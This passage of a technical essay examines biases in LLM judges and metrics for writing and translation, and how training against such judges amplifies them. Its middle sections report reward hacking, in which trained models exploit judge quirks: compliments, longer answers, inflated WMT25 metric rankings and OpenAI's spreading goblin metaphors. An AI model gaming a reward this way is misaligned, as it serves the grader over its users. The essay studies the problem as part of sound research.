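Griebel and Underwood measured faithfulness with CometKiwi. The two scores had a correlation of −0.037, but longer paragraphs tended to score lower on both, which hid part of the relationship. With length controlled for, the correlation was −0.083. The figure was −0.078 for human translations, −0.051 for Google Translate and +0.013 for TranslateGemma, a small language model trained for translation.

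These correlations are tiny. A correlation of −0.083 means one score accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. Translators may occasionally give up some accuracy for natural English, or CometKiwi may partly reward translationese, as Griebel and Underwood warn. They checked the metric by translating TranslateGemma's output back into the source language and measuring how much of the meaning survived. But a literal translation should be the easiest to reverse, so this check can't rule out a bias towards literal wording.

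A translation into modern English might also get a lower fluency score simply because it is modern, since the original English novels used to train the classifier date from 1800 to 1930. No human readers took part, so the study can't show which translations people would prefer. The study is relevant here mainly as another reason not to use CometKiwi in place of readers.

### A taste for typical text

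Readers may like familiar wording without being able to say where it comes from. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues estimate the strength of this taste with an equation like the earlier one for judges, in which the artifact is typicality and α takes the place of b:

rating = true quality + α × (log-probability of the answer) + noise

The log-probability is the average per token under a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has had no training on human ratings. For two answers to the same prompt, the expected difference is

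difference in rating = difference in quality + α × (difference in log-probability)

Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. They assumed the answers in each pair were equal in quality, which left typicality as the only systematic reason for one to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an error of about 0.07.

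Suppose one answer has half the perplexity of the other, a difference of 0.69 in natural-log perplexity. With α at 0.57, the usual formula for pairwise comparisons gives the more typical (lower-perplexity) answer a 60% chance of winning.

The published estimate of raters' taste for typical wording, α = 0.57, may partly reflect a reward for clarity. If each unit of log-probability came with extra clarity worth 0.3 points, the taste for typical wording alone would be 0.27, less than half the published estimate. Length could inflate the estimate in the same way if raters find longer answers more helpful. There is good evidence that raters have some taste for typical wording, but 0.57 is probably too high.

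Collecting more ratings from the same kind of people wouldn't stop a reward model from favoring conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that this can happen even when the model estimates its raters' preferences perfectly.

### Experts and casual readers

People with literary training seem to have a weaker preference of this kind. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) paid 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programs to imitate 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author. In a second test, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

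The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own excerpts. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt. The figures for prompted models are calculated from the published odds ratios.

| AI excerpt | Question | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | Which is better written? | 27% | 57% |
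| Prompted model | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
| Model trained on the author | Which is better written? | 58% | 70% |
| Model trained on the author | Which is closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |

When judging prompted writing, the experts chose the human excerpt a little less than three times as often as the AI one. Chakrabarty and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.13, which they describe as a preference of up to eight to one for human text. Their odds ratios make preferences look stronger because they divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds: (0.265/0.735)² = 0.13.

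A judge's apparent bias depends on which readers it is compared with. If a judge picked the prompted AI excerpt in half of these pairs, it would favor AI writing by 23 percentage points relative to the experts and disfavor it by 7 points relative to the general readers.

The experts were probably reacting to particular habits of the prompted models. They tended to reject excerpts that an AI detector rated as clearly machine-written, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that tendency. Training on an author's books removed most of the detectable habits, and the experts then slightly preferred the AI text. But the experts had written the human excerpts themselves, so they may have favored the style taught in their own programs. The prompted models are also old, and newer ones may do better with experts.

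General readers agreed with one another very little when they judged the prompted models' writing (kappa 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts), but an average over many readers can still be reliable. If κ is roughly the correlation between two readers' choices, the reliability of an average over n readers is

reliability = nκ / (1 + (n − 1)κ)

Nineteen general readers judged each of these pairs, which gives their average a reliability of 0.62. The average of the three experts who judged each pair has a reliability of 0.68. The two averages are therefore about equally dependable measures of each group's taste, but the general readers' average is a much weaker guide to what any one of them will like. In a larger test that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 people took a blind quiz in The New York Times, and 54% preferred the AI passages.

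### What authorship labels do

Readers may judge a text differently when they know who wrote it. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) measured this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose the version that better matched the style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw them swapped.

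| Labels | People chose the AI version | Models chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels made people choose the AI version 13.7 percentage points more often and models 34.3 points more often. All 13 models shifted more than people did on average. The effect was about as large when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. Without labels, the models chose the AI version slightly less often than people did, so in this test they had no extra preference for machine writing.

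The retelling that bans the letter "e" shows how much a label can change a model's judgments. Wright's version follows the rule, while GPT-4's breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time with correct labels and 64% of the time when it was labeled as human-written, and some of them praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose it less often under the human label, dropping from 39% to 18%, although only about 30 people saw this retelling under each set of labels.

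A second experiment used texts by 14 models, with the same 14 models as judges. Swapping the labels changed the verdict in 32.5% of cases. Random changes should go about equally in both directions, but there was a net shift of 25.8 points towards the text labelled human. Roughly 29% of verdicts moved towards that label and only 3% moved away from it.

The judges' explanations also changed with the labels. When a judge discussed adherence to the style's rules under both sets of labels, it argued for a different text under each set in 30% of cases, compared with 9% for clarity. A judge's stated reasons are therefore poor evidence of what it responded to. Human ratings are also a poor standard for wording if the raters knew, or thought they knew, which text came from a machine.

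### Short literary texts in Persian

Comparisons outside English are rarer. For *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) collected 100 short literary texts, mostly by amateurs, from Persian websites and had GPT-3.5 write 100 more on the same themes, such as love and despair. Two people scored all the texts for originality, fluency, flexibility and elaboration. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then scored the same texts.

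GPT-4o tended to score the model-written texts above the human ones. Tourajmehr and colleagues treated this as a bias and used Claude as their judge instead, but they don't report the human raters' average scores for the two sets of texts. The raters may have preferred the model's texts too, in which case GPT-4o was only agreeing with them.

The fluency results are better evidence of a problem. Fluency meant being grammatical and sounding natural to a Persian reader. Tourajmehr and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores match perfectly. GPT-4o's agreement with the human raters was 0.63 on the model's texts. On the human-written texts it was −0.26, so GPT-4o tended to give lower scores to the texts that people found more fluent. Claude's agreement on the human-written texts was 0.39, close to the 0.42 between the two human raters.

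The familiarity view predicts this kind of disagreement, but this is a single result among eight for GPT-4o, based on 100 texts and two raters.

A year later, the same team (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026, in *CLIN*) had five people rate these 200 texts again and compared the ratings with those of seven judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the average rank correlation between judges and people.

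| Quality | Human texts | Model texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.396 | 0.401 |
| Fluency (variety of ideas) | 0.296 | 0.364 |
| Elaboration | 0.347 | 0.333 |
| Creativity overall | 0.339 | 0.196 |
| Emotion | 0.196 | 0.089 |
| Attractiveness | 0.073 | 0.073 |

These correlations don't show whether judges overrate machine writing, because a judge could add a full point to every model text's score without changing them. The study also redefines fluency as the variety of ideas in a text, so it didn't repeat the test that produced −0.26.

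On creativity and emotion, the judges agreed with people less about model texts than about human ones, the reverse of GPT-4o's pattern for fluency. Perhaps GPT-3.5's texts were so similar to one another that there was little to rank. The judges' scores for attractiveness, the measure most relevant to whether judges and people like the same text, were almost unrelated to people's scores. Disagreement among the five raters may explain some of this, since no judge can closely match an average that is mostly noise.

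Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, found the opposite preference. Their judge gave human-written English stories an average of 2.69 out of 5 and model-written ones 2.02. The human stories included synopses of films plotted by professionals, while most of the Persian texts were by amateurs. Lu and colleagues also report the best of several judging set-ups, and their judges' repeated verdicts were only 40% consistent over three runs. A judge that scores model texts higher than human ones in one collection may therefore score them lower in another.

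### Choosing a standard

The natural standard for a general-purpose assistant is what its users prefer when they compare unlabeled answers. Many users are needed because they agree so little with one another. The two annotators in the markdown experiment, for example, were too few to establish what readers in general prefer. User ratings will also reward typical wording, which may be fine in a recipe but not in stories that a developer wants to be original.

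Developers who want to know whether text sounds natural should show native speakers two versions side by side. Readers in Ferstler and colleagues' study had a much clearer preference when they compared short chunks than after they read whole excerpts. A test of translation also needs bilingual readers, because someone who doesn't know the source can't tell whether a smooth translation has left something out. Bilingual readers can also recognize a good free translation of a joke or an idiom, which automatic scores often miss.

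Experts are the better standard when the text has to meet requirements that most readers can't check, as in medicine, or don't apply, as in literary publishing. They are less useful for predicting what the public will enjoy. A publisher who wanted to know whether a book would sell would learn more from the general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment than from the 28 writers.

When a task has a checkable outcome, that outcome is a better standard than anyone's taste. For example, an experimenter can run a program's tests or observe whether people manage to follow instructions. But a test of correctness can't rank two correct answers, and surface features matter most in such close comparisons. Even a mathematics benchmark needs human readers if it also grades how well the solutions are written.

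## What happens to models trained against such judges

A judge whose preferences differ slightly from readers' may still rank systems fairly well. Training a model on its scores is riskier, because the model changes its writing in response and can come to habitually produce features that the judge only slightly prefers.

### How training enlarges a small preference

A policy trained only to raise its reward can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

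objective = average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of that movement.

The policy that does best on this objective has a simple form. Shifting a little probability from one text to another stops paying when reward minus the cost of movement is the same for both, so r − β × ln(p/p₀) must be equal for all texts. Here r is a text's reward, p₀ is its probability under the starting model, and p is its probability under the trained policy. Solving for p gives

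p = p₀ × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points to any answer that opens by complimenting the question, and answers with and without the compliment are equally good. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a compliment by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. If the starting model compliments the question in 10% of its answers, the odds are 1 to 9, or 0.11. Training raises the odds to 0.82, so the model then compliments the question in 45% of its answers.

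The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Answers with a compliment, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |

Training can amplify a surface feature even if the judge matches human preferences exactly. Under the usual formula for pairwise comparisons, a response that scores 0.2 points higher has a 55% chance of winning. Raters who choose the response with a compliment 55 times out of 100 have only a slight preference for compliments, but training against a reward model that has learned this preference exactly can still make compliments more than four times as common.

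Repeated training has the same effect as a smaller β. If developers start a second round from the trained policy and use the same judge, the odds of a compliment rise by another factor of 7.4, and the share of answers with one goes from 45% to 86%.

Random errors in a judge do less harm than systematic ones. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested judges on LitBench, a collection of story pairs from Reddit, and the best ready-made judge agreed with people 73% of the time. If its other verdicts were wrong at random, the errors would mostly average out over thousands of sampled stories, though they would slow training down. If many of them shared a bias, for example towards ornate prose, the policy would learn to write that way. The agreement rate would be the same in both cases, so it's a poor guide to how safe a judge is to train on.

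The formula describes an endpoint, and developers usually stop training well before reaching it. The formula is most useful for predicting the direction and strength of a bias's effect.

### Which biases cancel

Many recent systems use a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Literary Translation*, give the usual rule for turning each answer's reward into an "advantage":

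advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

A bonus that every answer in the group receives raises the group's mean by the same amount, so it cancels out. The higher scores that some judges give to lower-resource languages are therefore harmless if all the answers to a Hindi prompt are in Hindi. They also cancel out of the earlier formula, because Z absorbs them. But if the policy sometimes answers a Hindi prompt in English, the bonus differs within the group, and training will favour whichever language scores higher.

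For the same reason, a judge's bias toward wording that sounds translated has an effect only when some answers sound more translated than others. Sampled answers nearly always differ in this way.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, it gives a tiny preference as much weight as a large one when answers are otherwise equally good. Suppose four of 16 equally good answers contain a list, which earns 0.2 points. Those four have an advantage of +1.73 and the other twelve −0.58. If the list earned only 0.02 points, the advantages would be the same, because the standard deviation would also be a tenth as large. When quality varies too, with a standard deviation of one point, the 0.2-point bonus separates the advantages of answers with and without a list by only about 0.2 instead of 2.3.

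The policy also has to produce a feature before the judge can reward it. A phrase that appears in 1% of a policy's answers will turn up in about 15% of groups of 16 answers, often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Longer answers

Length was an early example. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained policies on reward models in three settings and found that most of the rise in reward came from longer answers. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement. They attributed this mainly to the reward models, which had learned from their training data to score longer answers higher.

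This evidence on length is fairly strong because researchers can count words without relying on a judge. But it concerns old reward models. Recent prompted judges often penalize padding, so a policy trained against one of them might learn to write less.

### Translation systems trained on quality metrics

Translation offers a better test of what happens to quality, because people grade the systems each year in a competition called WMT, and some developers train their entries on automatic metrics. These metrics do the same job as reward models. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested how well the metric CometKiwi picks the better of two translations in difficult cases. CometKiwi did about as well as much larger reward models on German and better on Chinese.

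Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe a large gap between automatic and human rankings. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT is built on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its developers trained it using GRPO with two rewards, the metric XCOMET-XXL and verdicts from DeepSeek-V3 under a grading prompt called GEMBA. For most languages, the organizers' automatic ranking combined five scores, including a smaller XCOMET model and GEMBA verdicts from two other language models.

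Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of 16 language pairs. In the human ranking, it tied with the best entry in only two, English to Italian and English to Korean. The table shows some of the pairs in which it came first in the automatic ranking. The human ranks are ranges because some entries were too close to separate, and they include the human translation as an entry.

| Translation | Place in the human ranking | Human score (0 to 100) | Best machine score |
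|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English to Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Czech to German | 4–7 | 87.2 | 90.7 |
| English to Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English to Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Kocmi and colleagues say only that the training signal may explain the discrepancy. They note similar shifts for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or to choose among candidate translations. Before the human results came in, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the automatic ranking might favor systems that use metrics to choose among candidates.

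The explanation is plausible, but nobody graded a copy of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained without those rewards. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system for its size, doing best in ten language pairs among the openly licensed systems with at most 20 billion parameters.

The Arabic result probably has a different cause. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian Arabic, and metrics that estimate quality from the source text usually don't check which variety the translation is in. The training reward may not have checked either. That would be a serious flaw in the reward, but not a preference for translated wording.

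#### One model before and after adaptation

The competition's results also include Command A, a general-purpose model, and CommandA-WMT, a version adapted for the competition. The adaptation added training on preferences, a reasoning step and a method of choosing among candidate translations. In the table's automatic ranking, 1 is best.

| Translation | Automatic rank, original | Automatic rank, adapted | Human score, original | Human score, adapted |
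|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

People graded both versions in eight language pairs. The adapted version had a better automatic rank in all eight and a higher human score in six, though some of those gains were too small to be meaningful. In Egyptian Arabic, its automatic rank improved by more than four places while its human score fell by more than half. Too many things changed at once to attribute this to the training, but the comparison shows how far automatic and human scores can diverge for the same change.

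#### Whether the translations became more literal

Kocmi and colleagues report an extra analysis from the competition that bears directly on translationese. It covers 40 documents translated from English into Serbian, in nine versions. A translation researcher marked both errors and passages that departed from the source but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural.

These idiomatic passages made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation and about 3.5% in the translations by Shy-hunyuan-MT and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the other systems, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, the figure was about 1% or less. GemTrans, another system trained with reinforcement learning, had the highest figure at 5.7%, but errors affected 9.6% of its words.

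Shy-hunyuan-MT did better here than it should have if training on metrics always made translations more literal. Its result is hard to reconcile with a large effect. The analysis can't rule out a smaller one, because it had only one annotator, covered only one language, and didn't include the system as it was before that training.

#### Other human checks

Training on metrics can produce improvements that people notice. Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2025) trained translation models on preferences taken from a quality metric, and human evaluation confirmed the gains (*Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*).

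*Mending the Holes* (2026) trains a translation model with a method designed to stop imperfect translations from getting undeservedly high scores from neural metrics. In a blind comparison with LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca on English to Kannada, annotators preferred the trained model in 51% of cases, called 39% ties, and preferred LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca in 10%. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, the figures were 42%, 34% and 24%. Because the method was meant to correct the reward, these results are weaker evidence about training against ordinary metrics.

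Many developers check a metric-trained system with a different metric. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), for example, describes a translation model trained on an equal mixture of MetricX and chrF++, which counts matching words and strings of characters. The developers restored a penalty for drifting from the starting model and reported results in xCOMET. A different metric can reveal that the model has exploited a quirk of MetricX, but it is much less likely to reveal a preference that both metrics learned from similar human ratings.

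Taken together, the human results suggest that training on metrics usually improves translations, but that automatic scores can exaggerate the improvement.

### Literary translation with no human graders

Literary translation is harder to check because few people can judge it. Lin and colleagues trained models to translate English sentences containing metaphors and similes into Chinese, and language models did all the grading.

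The training data came from one large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which drafted each translation and revised it for up to eight rounds. In each round, the model wrote a more fluent version and another that better kept the literary effect, merged the two, and scored the result out of five, with a separate prompt for each step. Any two versions of a translation with different scores became a training pair, with the higher-scoring one as the winner. This gave about 180,000 pairs.

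Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on the best translations and trained a reward model on the pairs. They then continued with GRPO, using this reward:

reward = reward model's score + 0.05 × BLEU + format penalty

BLEU runs from 0 to 100, so a four-point gain adds 0.2 points to the reward, as much as the compliment did in the earlier example. Training therefore also rewards the policy for matching the words of a reference translation.

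Claude Opus 4.5 graded the results on a 100-point scale. The fine-tuned model scored 65.74, and GRPO raised this to 67.25. On a separate measure, which Claude graded without a reference translation, the score rose only from 72.66 to 73.03.

These gains may well be real, but Claude and Qwen could share a bias. If both overrate ornate Chinese, for example, Qwen will have marked ornate versions as winners, the reward model will have learned to reward them, and Claude's scores will have risen as the policy wrote more of them, even though a reader of Chinese fiction might have preferred the plainer version.

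Instead of using human graders, Lin and colleagues tested whether four judges agreed with one another. They explain that human graders would need to be bilingual and have literary expertise, which is scarce and expensive. When the judges compared pairs of the six translation systems, they agreed on which was better 88.9% of the time. On single translations, the rank correlation between judges (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.36 to 0.62.

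This agreement makes it unlikely that Claude's scores are arbitrary, but the four judges could also agree because they share a preference. One of them was the Qwen model whose scores had trained the reward model. The six systems also varied widely in ability, and judges who agree about them may still disagree about a difference of 1.51 points.

In the same study, three methods that learn from Qwen's preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model, lowered the scores Claude gave by 2.1 to 3.1 points. Training on Qwen's preferences therefore did not always raise Claude's scores. The small model trained with GRPO scored higher than its teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, on the main scale (67.25 against 65.62), but lower on the measure without a reference (73.03 against 74.15) and on stories by O. Henry, which were not in the training data (70.38 against 74.01). Some of its advantage was specific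 to one kind of text and one way of scoring.

The policy may not have moved far from its starting point, because Lin and colleagues used a very low learning rate and only three passes through the data. They set β to 0.01, at which the ideal policy would use almost any rewarded artifact almost all the time, so a longer run against the same reward could have made a shared bias more visible.

A small human test could check whether GRPO improved the translations. Bilingual readers would compare unlabeled translations of 400 sentences from before and after GRPO, side by side. If they had no preference, the GRPO version would win about 45% to 55% of the time. A win rate clearly above that range would confirm the improvement, and one clearly below it would show that the two models shared a bias toward worse translations.

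*DeepTrans* (2025) trained a literary translation model with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The paper reports a "stylization phenomenon" during training and advises developers to consider it carefully.

### Habits in released models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to use goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

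ChatGPT then had an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. It produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions explain part of this difference. OpenAI's staff looked for another cause by comparing answers to the same tasks with and without words for creatures such as goblins. The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

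The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion. The formula for the ideal policy doesn't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately, and the reward applied only to Nerdy answers. In a real model, the same network answers every prompt, so a change learned under one instruction can carry over to others.

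Developers can then spread a habit further by using a model's output as training data. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

The reward's preference for creature words, the growth of the habit and the creatures in the training data are all documented. It is a good inference that the reward caused the growth, but OpenAI did not report training a copy of the model without that reward. It also retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data together, so even if later models stop mentioning goblins, it will be hard to tell which remedy worked. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the reward came from a language model, so this is a well-supported case of a reward spreading a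 surface feature, but not necessarily of a model judge doing so.

There is less evidence about GPT-5's fiction. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), the German researcher Christoph Heilig found that OpenAI's GPT models consistently rated "pseudo-literary" nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. Heilig had argued in 2025 that GPT-5's stories, full of impressive-sounding metaphors that mean little, might result from training against model judges with this weakness.

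If judges like these supplied the reward, the formula predicts that such metaphors would become more common. But Heilig tested GPT models as judges after their release, which can't show what OpenAI used to train GPT-5. GPT-5 could also have learned the style from human raters who skimmed, or from fiction by earlier models in its training data. OpenAI could investigate this as it investigated the goblins, by checking whether answers with nonsensical metaphors received higher rewards than answers to the same prompt with plain sentences.

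### Translationese from supervised training

Models can also pick up translationese before any judge is involved. *Lost in Literalism* (Li et al.) traces it to the example translations used in supervised fine-tuning.

Three expert translators first marked overly literal passages in translations by several language models. A document counted as showing substantial translationese if such passages made up more than 20% of it. On average, 45.0% of English-to-Chinese and 51.1% of German-to-English translations met that threshold. Telling a model to translate more naturally did not reliably help. But when GPT-4 translated first and then polished the result, the share of translations with substantial translationese fell from 43% to 25%. The model could evidently produce more natural wording but wasn't doing so when asked to translate.

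The translators then marked a sample of widely used training examples. More than a fifth of the text was translationese in 40.4% of the English-to-Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German-to-English ones. A model trained on these examples will learn to stay close to the source when translating.

To test this, Li and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same source texts with three kinds of translation: the usual references, those references polished by GPT-4, and new translations by GPT-4. The new translations serve as a control, because if training on any GPT-4 text made a model's translations more natural, the polished references and the new translations should have helped equally.

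The three translators ranked the results for Llama from 1 (best) to 3:

| Training translations | Average rank, English to Chinese | Average rank, German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Usual references | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Direct translations by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| References polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The model trained on polished references did clearly better in Chinese and somewhat better in English. For one German sentence about amplifiers, the model trained the usual way wrote "wait with an authenticity", translating literally a verb that here means "offer". The model trained on polished references wrote "deliver a level of authenticity".

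This is good causal evidence, because the experimenters changed the training translations but kept the source texts the same. Li and colleagues also found that removing the examples with the highest perplexity made translations more natural, but this is less convincing because they also used perplexity to measure naturalness.

Supervised data can therefore produce translationese without a judge. Li and colleagues leave the effect of reinforcement learning to later work. In principle, both causes could operate in the same model. Supervised training determines how often a policy uses literal wording before reinforcement learning, and the judge's rewards then raise or lower the odds. If literal wording earns a bonus of 0.2 and β is 0.1, a policy that starts with literal wording in 40% of cases would end at 83%. With a penalty of 0.2, it would end at 8%.

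### Whether a judge has been shown to increase translationese

None of these experiments shows that training against a judge increases translationese. The idiom tests show that some metrics score literal translations higher, and the WMT results suggest that training on metrics can inflate automatic rankings. Nobody has yet measured literal wording before and after training against a biased judge.

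It's unclear whether training against a typical metric would make a model's writing more or less natural. *The Art of Asking* (2025) took machine-translated prompts in 12 languages, edited them to sound more natural, and scored 100 prompts before and after the edits with an XCOMET model. Scores fell in seven languages and rose in five. On a 100-point scale, the changes ranged from −2.95 in Czech to +2.90 in Basque and averaged −0.10.

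Such differences are small in a ranking, but they could matter in training. XCOMET normally runs from 0 to 1, so the Czech change is about −0.03. With β at 0.01, a drop of that size would make the ideal policy's odds of using the natural version about 19 times smaller. In Basque, the odds would be about 18 times greater. The original Basque translations were poor, however, so the edits may have raised that score by correcting mistakes rather than by changing the style.

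CometKiwi scored literal translations of idioms higher in every language of the idiom experiment, but it did not give lower scores to the more natural translations in *Lost in Literalism*. The Llama model's average score for English to Chinese rose from 80.0 with the usual references to 81.8 with polished ones. Direct translations by GPT-4 had almost the same effect (81.5), so the higher scores probably reflected greater accuracy. A policy trained on CometKiwi might learn to translate idioms word for word while improving in most other respects.

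Developers can also use a judge to discourage translationese. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes training rewards that include a judge prompted to penalize any passage that doesn't sound like a native speaker's. If that judge can recognize unnatural wording, the same training process that can amplify a judge's bias would instead make the model's translations sound more natural.

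#### An experiment that could show it

A convincing experiment would train the same starting model against two judges that catch errors equally well but differ in how much they favor translated wording. The judges could be copies of one model, one further trained on native German and the other on translated German, provided their verdicts then differed. The experimenters would train several policies against each judge, because the results of a single run can vary for reasons unrelated to the judge. Every run would use the same prompts, β and number of updates.

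A classifier trained on human originals and human translations would then measure how much of each policy's German sounds translated. The classifier must not be used to train the policies, or they may learn to produce text that it misclassifies.

effect = translated share under the judge that prefers translated wording − translated share under the judge that prefers native wording

Native readers would also compare the answers side by side, to check whether they notice the difference.

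As a further check, experimenters can use the formula for the ideal policy to predict the effect of training. Before training, they can estimate the judge's bonus for translated wording from pairs of answers with the same content. If training runs long enough, the log odds of translated wording should change by roughly that bonus divided by β. Halving β should therefore double the change, a pattern that few other explanations would predict.

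This would establish that a judge's preferences can cause translationese. To find out whether today's judges do cause it, the experimenters would also train policies against an unmodified judge and compare them with the starting model. Policies trained on a reward unrelated to wording, such as factual correctness, would show how much reinforcement learning in general changes the wording.

Repeating the experiment with two starting models would separate the judge's effect from that of the supervised data. One model would learn from ordinary reference translations and the other from polished ones. Suppose they start with translated-sounding wording in 40% and 20% of their answers, respectively, and the judge gives such wording a bonus of 0.1 points, with β at 0.1. Training against this judge would raise those rates to about 64% and 40%. The second model would end up where the first began, so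 the biased judge would have undone the benefit of polishing the references.

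## Whether a judge can be corrected

A biased judge can undo improvements made elsewhere in training, so developers want to correct the judge first. In the earlier equation, score = quality + b × artifact + noise, a correction has to remove b × artifact without changing quality. Developers who know which artifact biases the judge can take it out of the text, hide it from the judge, or estimate its effect and subtract it. If they have human judgments instead, they can measure the judge's error without knowing its cause. If they have neither, they can combine several judges and hope that the errors cancel, or get one judge to evaluate more carefully.

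### When the artifact is known

Style-control regression subtracts the estimated effect of a known artifact, but it works only for artifacts a program can count, such as length or headings. Rewriting avoids this limit by having another model put both answers into the same style before the judge sees them.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in an "attractive" style and then in a humorous one. Self-preference, measured as a model's win rate for itself minus the gold win rate, fell from 8.4 points to 7.2 and 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 2.0 points to 1.4 and 1.2 for the 72-billion-parameter version. These drops are small enough that they could be partly chance, though all four changes went in the same direction. Most of the preference remained, perhaps because rewriting keeps each model's choice of content.

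A stricter kind of rewriting makes the two answers identical except for the point in dispute. Zhou, Luo and colleagues wrote a prompt for this when they measured the perplexity of exam answers. The rewriting model has to mark the essential part of each answer, discard anything else that hints at the choice, and check that the remaining words match. This suits questions with one-line answers, but it wouldn't work for two essays on modern art because they differ in too many places.

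Rewriting is also the wrong remedy when the wording is part of what the judge should grade, as in translation. Rewriting could add translationese to both texts if the rewriting model handles the language poorly.

#### How DIBJudge works

Zhang and colleagues designed DIBJudge (DIB stands for "disentangled information bottleneck") to keep the artifact out of the judge's input. A small language model turns the text into two representations, each with a long list of numbers for every token. The judge receives only the verdict representation, Z_r. The bias representation, Z_b, is used only during training, when it is meant to capture the artifact.

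The training objective uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells you about B. It is zero when the two are unrelated. Training tries to minimize

−I(Y; Z_r) + β × I(X; Z_r) − γ × I(S; Z_b) + λ × I(Z_r; Z_b)

where X is the text, Y is the correct verdict, S is the artifact, and β, γ and λ are weights. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty in policy training.) Mutual information is very hard to calculate for lists this long, so Zhang and colleagues replace each term with something easier:

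loss = prediction + β × compression + γ × capture + λ × separation

The prediction term is the standard loss for a judge that answers in words. It is low when the judge, given Z_r, assigns a high probability to the correct verdict.

Compression limits how much of the text gets into Z_r. The model produces each number in Z_r by drawing from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and pays a cost of

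½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

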